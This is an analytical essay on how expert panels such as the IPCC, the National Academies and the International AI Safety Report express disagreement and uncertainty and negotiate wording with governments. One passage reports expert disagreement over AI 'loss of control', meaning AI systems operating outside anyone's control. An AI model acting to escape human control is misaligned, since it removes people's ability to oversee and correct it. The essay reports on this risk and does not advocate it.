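The dates and starting points differ slightly, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but ice flow accounts for much of the increase after 2007. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took the new IPCC figures as evidence that the old ones had been too conservative. He also pointed to a new survey of 90 sea-level specialists, whose typical range for high emissions was 70 to 120 cm by 2100, compared with the IPCC's 52 to 98 cm. By 2021 the IPCC's authors were using such judgements themselves. The figure of nearly 2 m came partly from a structured elicitation of ice-sheet experts, and the authors kept it separate from the main range because they had low confidence in it.

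This was a better solution than the one in 2007 because the agreed range stayed narrow enough for most planning, while engineers designing something that must not fail also had a worst-case figure. Nearly 2 m is still at the low end of what Hansen had thought almost certain, so the later reports did not fully support the IPCC's boldest critics.

### Does consensus make findings too cautious?

Some researchers think the sea-level case is part of a pattern. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and a dramatic claim that turns out wrong hurts them more than a mild one. *Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book on assessments of acid rain, ozone and ice sheets, also pointed to pressure within panels to present a single view. Wilson (2026), in *A simple climate change model for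 the concerned public*, draws on the book and calls the IPCC's large assessments "inevitably conservative". He thinks authors leave out high estimates partly because opponents could use a public disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

These works are less independent than they look. Oppenheimer helped to write the 2007 article, the 2013 paper and the 2019 book, and all of them discuss the sea-level dispute. Anyone who wants to show a general bias also has to count the projections that turned out too high. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. Wilson puts the warming that followed at 0.14°C in 1991–2000 and 0.21°C in 2001–2010. Part of the gap arose because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed, but the IPCC certainly hadn't played down the warming. In 2013 the IPCC's authors wrote that their predecessors had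 probably overstated the increase in drought since the 1970s. The 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers and the 1956 report to the American public were also far too alarming, though in neither case had a full panel weighed the words carefully.

"Inevitably" is therefore too strong. A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that people who must agree drop the highest and lowest estimates. When the possible outcomes are symmetrical, this makes the range too narrow without moving its centre. But the possible outcomes for sea-level rise are lopsided, because ice sheets could add much more than expected but not much less. In the flood barrier example, the top of the range is 24 cm above the median and the bottom only 15 cm below it. A panel that trims both ends there cuts more from the top, so its report will look too cautious about predicting large rises even if no member wanted to reassure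 anyone.

"Cautious" also means different things to different people. For a scientist, it means leaving out an effect she can't yet measure, while for an engineer it means building a wall higher in case that effect is real. If the engineer assumes the scientist's range already allows for the effect, he will build the wall too low.

### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, don't have to endorse every sentence. The writers decide the content and the chair is responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. An adviser who disagrees with a passage can therefore stay on the panel without endorsing it, and the writers don't have to find wording that everyone accepts.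 But readers can't infer from the list of over 100 contributors that any of them agrees with a particular claim.

Where experts disagree, the report often describes the competing views. The January 2025 edition did this for loss of control, meaning a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause this. It also reported that experts disagreed about whether it might happen within the next several years: some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so serious.

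An official who reads this learns that experts hold all three views, which a consensus sentence such as "the risk is uncertain" would have hidden. But she doesn't learn how many hold each one. She might reasonably give loss of control a low priority if 95 of 100 specialists thought it implausible, but not if 40 thought it likely. The writers could have asked their own advisers for probabilities, as an elicitation does, though this would only show what the people they had chosen believe.

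In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues moved some way towards this. To make the possible futures more specific, they used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and practised forecasters. They write in the executive summary that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They give no probabilities there, so a government would have to prepare for all three or guess which to take most seriously.

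### One message or a range of views

Panels have good reasons to want a single message. Negotiators can use one agreed figure more easily than five, and most officials can't judge which of five experts has the best argument. Hulme notes that Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, wanted to bring order to what he saw as "chaos" in the public's view of climate science. An early result was an agreed range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled, which gave the policy debate a common starting point. A published dissent can also mislead if readers give one eccentric member as much weight as the fourteen who disagree.

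However, a panel that relies on unanimity for its authority is easy to attack. If people believe good science always produces agreement, a critic needs only one qualified dissenter to discredit the whole report. Hulme points out that the IPCC's defenders and many of its critics share this belief. Courts and parliaments don't depend on unanimity. A five-to-four court ruling still binds because people accept the procedure, and Hulme cites scholars who think scientific bodies could earn trust in the same way. One of them, the political scientist David Guston, argued in 2006 that a body which hides its disagreements "beneath a cloak of consensus" is not fully democratic, and proposed that scientific panels vote.

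A vote can't settle how fast the ice will melt the way a court settled the Florida election, and a body that voted on every estimate might encourage governments to appoint members for their votes. Elicitation avoids some of these problems because an organiser can publish all the answers without choosing one. However, it takes more time, and an average of fifteen guesses can look more precise than it is.

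A panel can give an agreed judgement on some findings and record its members' disagreement on others. The geneticists of 1956 could have jointly signed the advice to keep radiation doses low and printed their separate estimates beside it, with each member's assumptions. They would have lost some authority at first, but the public might have trusted them more in December 1958, when one of them reported that cells can repair some of the damage.

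Officials also need more detail when they have more to lose. An average of the five experts' estimates would be enough for a minor decision, but the minister has to decide by 2055 whether to begin fifteen years of building work on the flood barrier. If she reads only that the risk is "about one in twenty", she may leave the decision to her successors. If she also reads that one of the five puts the risk at 30%, and why, she can ask what measurement would show who is right, and pay for it while there is still time to build.

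## Putting uncertainty into words that readers understand

Suppose the flood barrier panel has agreed that there is about one chance in twenty of the sea rising more than the barrier can handle by 2070. It could describe this outcome as "very unlikely", as having "a small probability", or as having a "5%" chance. All three are accurate, but experiments since 2009 suggest that readers draw quite different conclusions from them.

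### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales, called likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms express probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
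| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" also correctly describes something with a 95% chance of happening. Many readers probably take "likely" to mean that "very likely" does not apply.

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both. It is different from probability. You can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while a stranger's tip that a horse has a 95% chance of winning deserves little confidence.

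Authors choose a scale according to how much they know. If they know that the sea will rise but not how far, or can give a range but no probability for it, they state their confidence in that finding. If they can give a probability, they use a likelihood term, which implies at least high confidence unless they state a lower level. If they barely understand the process, they report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a figure such as 90–95% to a likelihood term.

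The IPCC wanted common rules because its working groups had used the scales differently in 2007. Working Group I mostly stated likelihoods, Working Group III only rated evidence and agreement, and Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence. In its mistaken claim about the Himalayan glaciers, Working Group II described a likelihood as "very high", a term from the confidence scale.

Even with common rules, the meaning of a likelihood is not obvious. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which describe how often a method would be right if repeated many times, and others with Bayesian statistics, which describe how strongly to believe a claim. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to whichever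 method was used. A minister, however, will almost certainly read them as the chance that something happens.

### Rewriting one result

The specialist's version of the panel's finding gave a 5–95% range of 27 to 66 cm of sea-level rise by 2070, with moving ice sheets causing most of the larger rises. The panel could put this into the IPCC's language in four steps.

1. The members write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. For the chance of a rise above 66 cm, the five estimates run from 1% to 30%.
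2. They rate the evidence and agreement. They have good records of past sea level but fewer studies of fast-moving ice, and one member disagrees sharply about the risk. For rises above 66 cm they settle on medium evidence and medium agreement, and therefore medium confidence.
3. They convert the percentages. The range from 5% to 95% contains 90% of the probability, so a rise within it is "very likely". The 5% above it is "very unlikely".
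4. They add the confidence level where it is lower than readers would assume.

The result might read, "The sea at the barrier will very likely rise by 27 to 66 cm by 2070. A larger rise is very unlikely (medium confidence), but faster ice flow could cause one."

Writing "very unlikely" instead of a percentage makes the advice easier to read, but it removes a number the minister needs. Suppose a flood would cost $10 billion and raising the barrier would cost $600 million. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the expected loss is $500 million, which is less than the cost of the work. If it is 10%, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the work is worth paying for. "Very unlikely" covers both, so even a minister who knows the scale can't decide from the words alone. If she thinks the term means one chance in three, she will expect to lose $3.3 billion and start building at once.

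### How readers interpret the words

Readers commonly misread statements of uncertainty. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

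One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of terms at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 41% when they did.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
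|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader was nearly right about "likely" and "very likely", but interpretations varied widely, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Having the table of official ranges one click away helped only a little. Readers' ranges for these four terms fell entirely within the official ones 6% of the time without the table and 13.5% of the time with it.

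The wording of the sentences may explain some of the errors on the low terms. Budescu and colleagues had reworded four sentences to get enough low terms, and some readers saw double negatives such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number for a low term.

In 2012 the same researchers repeated the test with a nationally representative sample of Americans. How people read the terms varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, but printing the numbers helped regardless. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading in Budescu's research as 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". These averages make the typical reader look less accurate than the medians do. The official range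 for "very unlikely" begins at zero, so people who misread it can only guess too high, and a few very high answers raise the average a lot.

In a larger study in 2014, almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample took the probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers understood the terms as the IPCC meant them when they saw the words alone, and 40% when the numbers followed in brackets. Adding the numbers also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful to a body with 195 member governments.

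Most readers still gave a wrong answer when the right one was printed in front of them. Budescu suggested to journalists that people's own opinions about the climate had influenced their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. If so, better wording can remove only part of the error.

### Whether to change the scale

Two IPCC authors disagreed about how to respond to the 2014 results. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the current terms, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a word seldom know it, so they are unlikely to object. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others understand a term as they do. Ravindranath could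 still be right about policymakers, since the researchers tested members of the public.

Budescu recommended that the IPCC print a range beside every term, and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows. The 2009 experiment supports this, because readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower answers. He also wanted the IPCC to redefine the terms so that they matched everyday use and their ranges didn't overlap. "Likely", for example, might mean 60–85%.

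Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that many organisations have standard vocabularies for expressing uncertainty but have tested few of them. They set new numerical ranges for the words based on how Americans use them, then compared those ranges with the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of the answers fit the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

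Using different people for the test was good practice, but the comparison favours the new scale because wider ranges catch more answers. If every term meant 0–100%, every answer would be correct, but readers would learn nothing from the terms. New definitions would also make old and new reports hard to compare. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that humans were causing global warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and readers can follow that rise in confidence only if the words keep their meanings. Printing the numbers does not have this drawback, but in 2014 the IPCC's summaries gave them only in a footnote.

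### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Readers can also interpret the probability correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 481 people read a flood forecast containing either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They then completed a sentence with one of two reasons, that the area was close to the river or that it was far away.

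People who read that a flood was "unlikely" and people who read that there was "a small possibility" of one both thought the chance was around 20%. But 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of the other group. When a scientist used one of these phrases for a temperature rise of 3°C, 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also made people think of extreme outcomes. When asked to name a sea-level rise that fitted the phrase, 60% of those given "unlikely" chose one that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility".

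In another experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

| What people read | Scientists they thought would agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

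The wording didn't change how worried people were in this experiment, though it did in a later one. Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to flee a landslide described as "unlikely" than one described as having "a small probability".

They recommend affirmative wording for scientifically supported events that have a low probability, and would keep "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely dismiss, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. They did not test scientists or policymakers. The flood barrier panel would lose nothing by following this advice and also giving the number: "There is a small probability (about 5%) that the sea will rise by more than 66 cm by 2070 (medium confidence)."

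### Reports without a common scale

The National Academies appear to let each committee choose how to express uncertainty. The 2002 committee on fuel economy concluded that smaller, lighter cars had "probably" led to more deaths, but readers couldn't tell from that word whether the committee was 55% or 95% sure.

In the opening pages of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that fewer than 10% of people "likely" use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks. They don't state there what probability "likely" means or what success rate "reliably" means. The success rate matters because the length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on how often it has to succeed.

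Writers without a fixed scale can use ordinary English and don't have to produce a probability that the evidence can't support. Nobody has the data to calculate the chance that people will lose control of AI, and calling it "very unlikely" on a fixed scale would suggest that someone does. But without a scale, if a risk goes from "plausible" in one edition to "likely" in the next, an official can't tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording. A fixed scale also lets outsiders check a body's record, since at least two-thirds of the outcomes it calls "likely" should happen.

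The AI report could adopt the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement but not its probabilities. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would describe what is known about loss of control fairly well, and by using that rating the report would warn officials not to treat the subject as settled in either direction.

### Predicting what readers will think

To choose between such phrases, an author needs a sense of what readers know and how they will interpret the text. Experts don't seem to be very good at judging this, although none of these experiments asked IPCC authors to predict readers' answers. The IPCC relies on readers adopting the official meanings from a table, and most of those tested did not. Budescu and colleagues also cite Patt and Schrag, who found in 2003 that people who use probability words interpret them differently from people who hear them, and that interpretations vary with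 how serious the event is.

Some IPCC authors may not know the scale well. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC and found that physical scientists were more familiar with the guidance than the others (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). A social scientist who uses "likely" in its everyday sense could mislead a reader who has studied the scale.

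Writers can print "5%" beside a phrase while knowing little about their readers, but they need to know more to choose the phrase, because its effect depends on what readers already believe. In the last of the UK experiments, "unlikely" made a temperature rise seem less widely accepted among scientists mainly when readers already expected at least that much warming. When the projected rise was higher than they expected, the wording made little difference. A phrase that works for officials in one government may therefore mislead officials in another.

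Assessment bodies could test how readers understand their wording instead of guessing. One of the UK experiments took 301 people about five minutes each online. A body that spends years on a report would have time to test its ten most important sentences on a few hundred officials before publishing them, though it would need to include officials from more than one country.

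## Review and approval by governments

The flood barrier panel has now worded its finding that there is a small probability (about 5%) of the sea rising by more than 66 cm by 2070. Whether the minister reads that sentence depends on who else has to agree to it. If the panel were a National Academies committee, her ministry would see the text only when it was finished. If it worked like the International AI Safety Report, an adviser nominated by her government could object, but the writers could keep the sentence anyway. If it worked like the IPCC, officials from her government or any other member government could hold up the sentence until they were satisfied with it.

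### The Academies and their sponsors

Governments have the least power over the wording of reports at the National Academies. A law Congress passed in December 1997 bars a federal agency from using an Academies committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. An agency that pressed a committee to soften a finding would therefore risk losing the right to use the report.

The committee has to satisfy its reviewers and the monitor instead. It must answer every comment, but it can reject one if it gives its reasons. A reviewer who thought 5% was too low for the flood barrier could make the committee defend the figure but not change it. The Academies print the reviewers' names in the finished report, with a notice that the reviewers did not see the final draft and were not asked to endorse the conclusions.

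A sponsor cannot alter an Academies report, but it controls the money and can stop the study. In August 2017 the US Interior Department told the Academies to stop work on a study of whether surface coal mining in Appalachia harms the health of people nearby. The department had commissioned the study a year earlier, under the previous president, for about $1 million. It said it was reviewing its larger grants because of its budget. The committee had already begun meeting, but it never published a report.

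### The AI Safety Report and its advisers

Governments have a little more access to the text of the International AI Safety Report, through the advisers they nominate. But if the writers reject an adviser's objection, neither the adviser nor the government can take it further.

This makes the report quick to finish and hard to water down, but also easy for a government to withdraw from. The United States nominated an adviser for the first full edition but not for the second, which was published anyway, so American officials can truthfully say their government had no part in it.

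The chair's judgement matters more here than in the other two bodies. An Academies committee has a monitor to stop it if it dismisses a good criticism, and IPCC chapters have review editors. The AI report's writers take comments from many people, but none of those people can stop publication if the writers handle a comment badly.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's rules distinguish three ways in which governments can agree to a text.

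| Term | What governments do | Where the IPCC uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer text of the Synthesis Report |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | The chapters of the working group reports |

The IPCC's 195 member governments usually approve only twenty or thirty pages of a report. They accept the other two thousand or so without negotiating the wording.

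Once the chapters are finished, the authors send governments a draft of the summary and revise it in response to their written comments. Delegates and authors then meet for about a week to go through the revised draft sentence by sentence. Suppose they reach the sentence about the flood barrier. One delegate asks to delete "about 5%" because the number will alarm people. Another wants to add that poor coastal cities cannot afford higher barriers. A third wants the sentence to say that the sea will not rise by more than 66 cm. The authors reject the third request because the chapter doesn't support it. They may accept the second if another chapter contains the evidence. If the first delegate still insists on the deletion, the chair may send a few delegations and authors to another room to find wording that everyone can accept.

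The authors can block a statement that the chapters contradict, but they can't keep one that a government refuses to accept, however well the chapters support it. An official can therefore rely on what an approved summary includes more than on what it omits. If the summary has nothing on a subject she cares about, she should check the chapters before concluding that the authors found nothing.

Authors sometimes also edit the chapters to match the approved summary, for example when it uses a different term or rounds a figure differently. The rules allow only the changes that consistency requires. This looks odd to outsiders because a summary is supposed to follow the chapters. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of corrupting the review process because Santer had edited his chapter after governments approved the summary. Santer replied that he had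 made the changes in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the rules required.

### What changes between draft and summary

Most accounts of approval sessions are anecdotes from people who attended. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received with the final texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, and shows that every summary grew longer.

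| Summary | Growth in the fourth assessment (2007) | Growth in the fifth assessment (2013–14) |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (physical science) | 25% | 20% |
| Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | 17% | 25% |
| Working Group III (limiting climate change) | 53% | 27% |
| Synthesis Report | 31% | 35% |

The need for consensus probably explains much of why summaries tend to get longer during government review. A delegate who dislikes a sentence can often be satisfied with a qualification or an extra example, and few other delegates will mind, but deleting the sentence upsets everyone who wanted it. If delegates cannot agree on any wording, a whole passage can disappear.

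Longer summaries were not always harder to read. Four of the eight became easier to read during review and approval and four became harder, according to a standard measure based on word and sentence length. Four of the eight scored about as well as professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, and the others scored notably lower.

Mach and colleagues classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary from the IPCC's Working Group II. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the approval session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the session. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38% of the purposes behind the authors' changes and 23% of those behind the session's changes, while policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%. On these figures, the week of negotiation that critics complain about accounts for about a third of the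 changes, and few of those look like attempts to distort the science.

Mach and colleagues chose that summary because they knew it best. Christopher Field co-chaired Working Group II for the fifth assessment, while Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea directed the science in its support unit. They also judged the purpose of each change themselves. A delegate who asks for a softer verb may describe it as a matter of clarity, and someone who had spent five years getting the report finished might be inclined to agree. Mach and colleagues published the full list of changes, so a sceptic can classify them again.

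The choice of summary matters more, because the detailed count covers one with relatively few deletions. In that summary, Working Group II's from 2014, about 12 words were deleted for every 100 added, compared with 33 in Working Group III's 2014 summary and 47 in Working Group II's 2007 summary. The count also gives every change equal weight, so replacing one word counts as much as removing a graph.

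Individual passages show where governments pushed hardest:

| Passage in the fifth assessment | Words in the draft sent to governments | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming after 1998 | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 |
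| Box in the Synthesis Report on the climate convention's objective | 156 | 0 |

Governments seem to have wanted more explanation in the passages on temperature and economic damage, which had already attracted press attention. The passage on international cooperation was cut by two-thirds. Working Group III's summary also lost three figures and ten panels that showed emissions by region or by countries' income.

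Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. After the approval session in Berlin in April 2014, he complained in an open letter that governments had rejected any text that might weaken their position in the climate talks. He suggested calling the document a summary "by" policymakers rather than "for" them. He didn't accuse the delegates of behaving badly, since they were doing what their governments had sent them to do. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the authors were asking them to approve, by consensus, an assessment of which kinds of agreement worked.

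### How the carbon budget got through

The carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. It was at least as awkward for governments as the passage on cooperation, but it went from a few papers to an approved summary in just over four years.

In April 2009 Myles Allen and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon in total would most likely cause peak warming of 2°C. People had already emitted about half of that. In the same issue, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated how much carbon dioxide could be released by 2050 with various chances of staying below 2°C. Other groups soon also found that warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, almost regardless of timing.

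The authors of Working Group I's 2013 report assessed these studies together. Reto Knutti, who had worked on Meinshausen's paper, helped lead the chapter on long-term projections. They judged that each trillion tonnes of carbon was likely to cause between 0.8 and 2.5°C of warming. The budget then follows from a division:

$$\text{carbon budget} = \frac{\text{limit on warming}}{\text{warming per trillion tonnes of carbon}}$$

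If warming per trillion tonnes is 1.65°C, the middle of the range, the budget for 2°C is 2 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.21 trillion tonnes. That gives only an even chance of staying below the limit, because the true value is as likely to be above the middle of the range as below it. A two-in-three chance requires assuming about 2°C per trillion tonnes, which lowers the budget to one trillion. Allowing for warming from other greenhouse gases reduces it to about 790 billion tonnes. People had emitted about 515 billion by 2011, which left about 275 billion, or less than thirty years of emissions at the rate then.

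Governments approved this passage in Stockholm in September 2013. Mach and colleagues observed that delegates discussed the politically sensitive passages, including this one, at particular length. The final version gives totals for three probabilities, with and without the other gases, which helps explain why it was nearly twice as long as the draft. A minister who wants one number has to choose a probability first, which is reasonable because the authors should not decide how much risk a government takes.

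One objection to the carbon budget is that it comes close to telling governments what to do. The IPCC is supposed to avoid prescribing policy, but saying that only a fixed amount of carbon can still be emitted strongly implies that emissions have to stop. The authors replied that the calculation works for any limit and that governments had chosen 2°C themselves.

Fairness is a harder problem, because a single global total raises the question of who used up the first half. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, still objects that the models behind its warming projections take too little account of rich countries' past emissions. The 2013 summary left the question open by giving only one total for the whole world. Each government could accept that limit without accepting anything about its own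 share, which may be why governments approved the budget in Stockholm but not the graphs of emissions by income group in Berlin seven months later.

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget have also been less stable than the word "budget" suggests. In 2018 the IPCC raised its estimate by about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about seven years of emissions, because of better methods and understanding. The political scientist Oliver Geden had warned in 2015 that advisers were under pressure to keep finding ways to stretch the budget so that politicians could keep saying there was still time. The revision had good scientific reasons, but to a minister who had planned around the old figure, it would have looked much like a response to that pressure.

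### Shared ownership and dilution

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments can't easily disown what they have agreed. If a delegate at the climate talks disputes a finding, others can point out that his own government approved the sentence. Delegates also learn the science during the approval week by questioning the people who assessed it. The benefit is plausible, but Mach and colleagues compared texts, so their data can't show whether governments felt more bound by the result.

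In at least one clear case, governments approved a report's summary and some of them later resisted endorsing the report. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it. Their earlier approval still limited what they could say, and they disputed the verb in the conference text without challenging the findings.

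Kari De Pryck, a political scientist who studied the approval of the 2014 Synthesis Report's summary, treats its consensus as a compromise that authors and delegates construct, rather than a fact about the science that they discover. It therefore matters who gets to shape the compromise, and Hannah Hughes argues in her 2024 book *The IPCC and the Politics of Writing Climate Change* that governments are far from equal in this. A rich country can send a large delegation with specialists who have read the chapters, while a poor one may send one or two people, who can't cover several side meetings at once and may have to fly home before the session ends.

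The people who had worked on the deleted graphs disagreed about their removal. Some of the report's authors thought that governments had removed plain facts. Navroz Dubash and two other authors pointed out in *Science* in 2014 that how countries are grouped has political implications. Putting a country in the "upper-middle income" group, for instance, suggests that it should cut its emissions along with the others in that group. A delegate who objects to the grouping has noticed a value judgement that the authors may have missed.

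Government approval dilutes the summary, but this does less harm than it seems to, because the full chapters remain public and governments can't edit them. A specialist can find the missing graphs there within an hour, but people who read only the summary, including most ministers, won't see them. Approval still seems worthwhile for findings about the physical world, where governments mostly ask for more explanation. It works badly when the findings are about the governments themselves. An assessment of whether treaties work might do better under the Academies' rules, with no delegates in the room, even though fewer governments would then feel bound by it.

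### Six failures to agree on a timetable

Because the IPCC makes decisions by consensus, any government can block a decision about the Panel's own work, just as it can block a sentence submitted for approval. Since 2024, a group of governments has used this power to stop the Panel from setting dates for its next reports. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, says governments normally approve such a timetable in "a matter of minutes".

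In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the Synthesis Report of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear in 2029, but not when the three working group reports should come out before it (Keating, *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*, 2026). They failed again to agree on those dates in Sofia that summer. In Hangzhou in February 2025, they finished more than 30 hours late and allowed the authors to continue, but set no deadline (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). Meetings in Lima and Bangkok also failed to settle the dates. The co-chairs had meanwhile moved their proposed date for the last of the three reports from mid-summer 2028 to September, but this persuaded no one.

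By the meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, time was short. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 global stocktake only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. Delegates reduced seven options to four, which Bomzan sets out:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Reports ready for the November 2028 summit |
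|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The first and third options differ by nine months for one report and ten months for another. Governments had already spent far longer than that arguing about the options.

Those who want all three reports in 2028 point out that negotiators would otherwise have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022. Those predate 2024, the first year in which the world averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and the new reports are meant to cover what happens after warming passes that level. Joeri Rogelj, an IPCC author from Belgium, thinks assessments are of no use if they aren't available when policymakers need them. AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate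 reports* (2026) counts nearly 80 climate-vulnerable countries on this side, in addition to the European ones.

At Addis Ababa, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). China and Kenya have also pressed for more time. Saudi Arabia objected that approval sessions would be too close together and that reviews would overlap, which small governments could not cope with. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, thinks a fast process can't be inclusive, because scientists in poorer countries take longer to get research published and find it harder to leave their jobs for unpaid work. India and Russia also object in principle to a scientific body following the calendar of a political negotiation. Vautard replies that the co-chairs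 based their dates on the workload, not the summit.

Each side suspects the other's motives. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, calls the debate a "stalling tactic" by some countries, and others have noted that many large oil producers are among those asking for delay. Russia's economy ministry called that a "deliberate misrepresentation". Oil can't be the whole explanation, because Kenya is also asking for delay and is not a major oil producer. But developing countries are divided over what they need. Zambia thought the reports could be ready for the stocktake if the IPCC kept reviews from overlapping and gave poorer countries more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. If inclusion were the only concern, a proposal like Zambia's should have been a good basis for a deal.

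The delay also hurts some of the people it is supposed to help. Scientists from developing countries often face stricter visa rules and have to plan travel long in advance, which they can't do without a timetable. The session in Addis Ababa ran past its scheduled end, and delegates from smaller and poorer countries had trouble staying. Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026) reports that Skea suspended it that Friday night and called it a "profound disappointment".

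Governments could have voted on the date. The IPCC's rules require them to make every effort to reach consensus, but if they can't agree on a procedural matter, they may vote on it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. They have not done so. A majority that forced through a date would still need the outvoted governments to agree to every line of three summaries two years later, and a government that resented the date could retaliate by objecting to the text.

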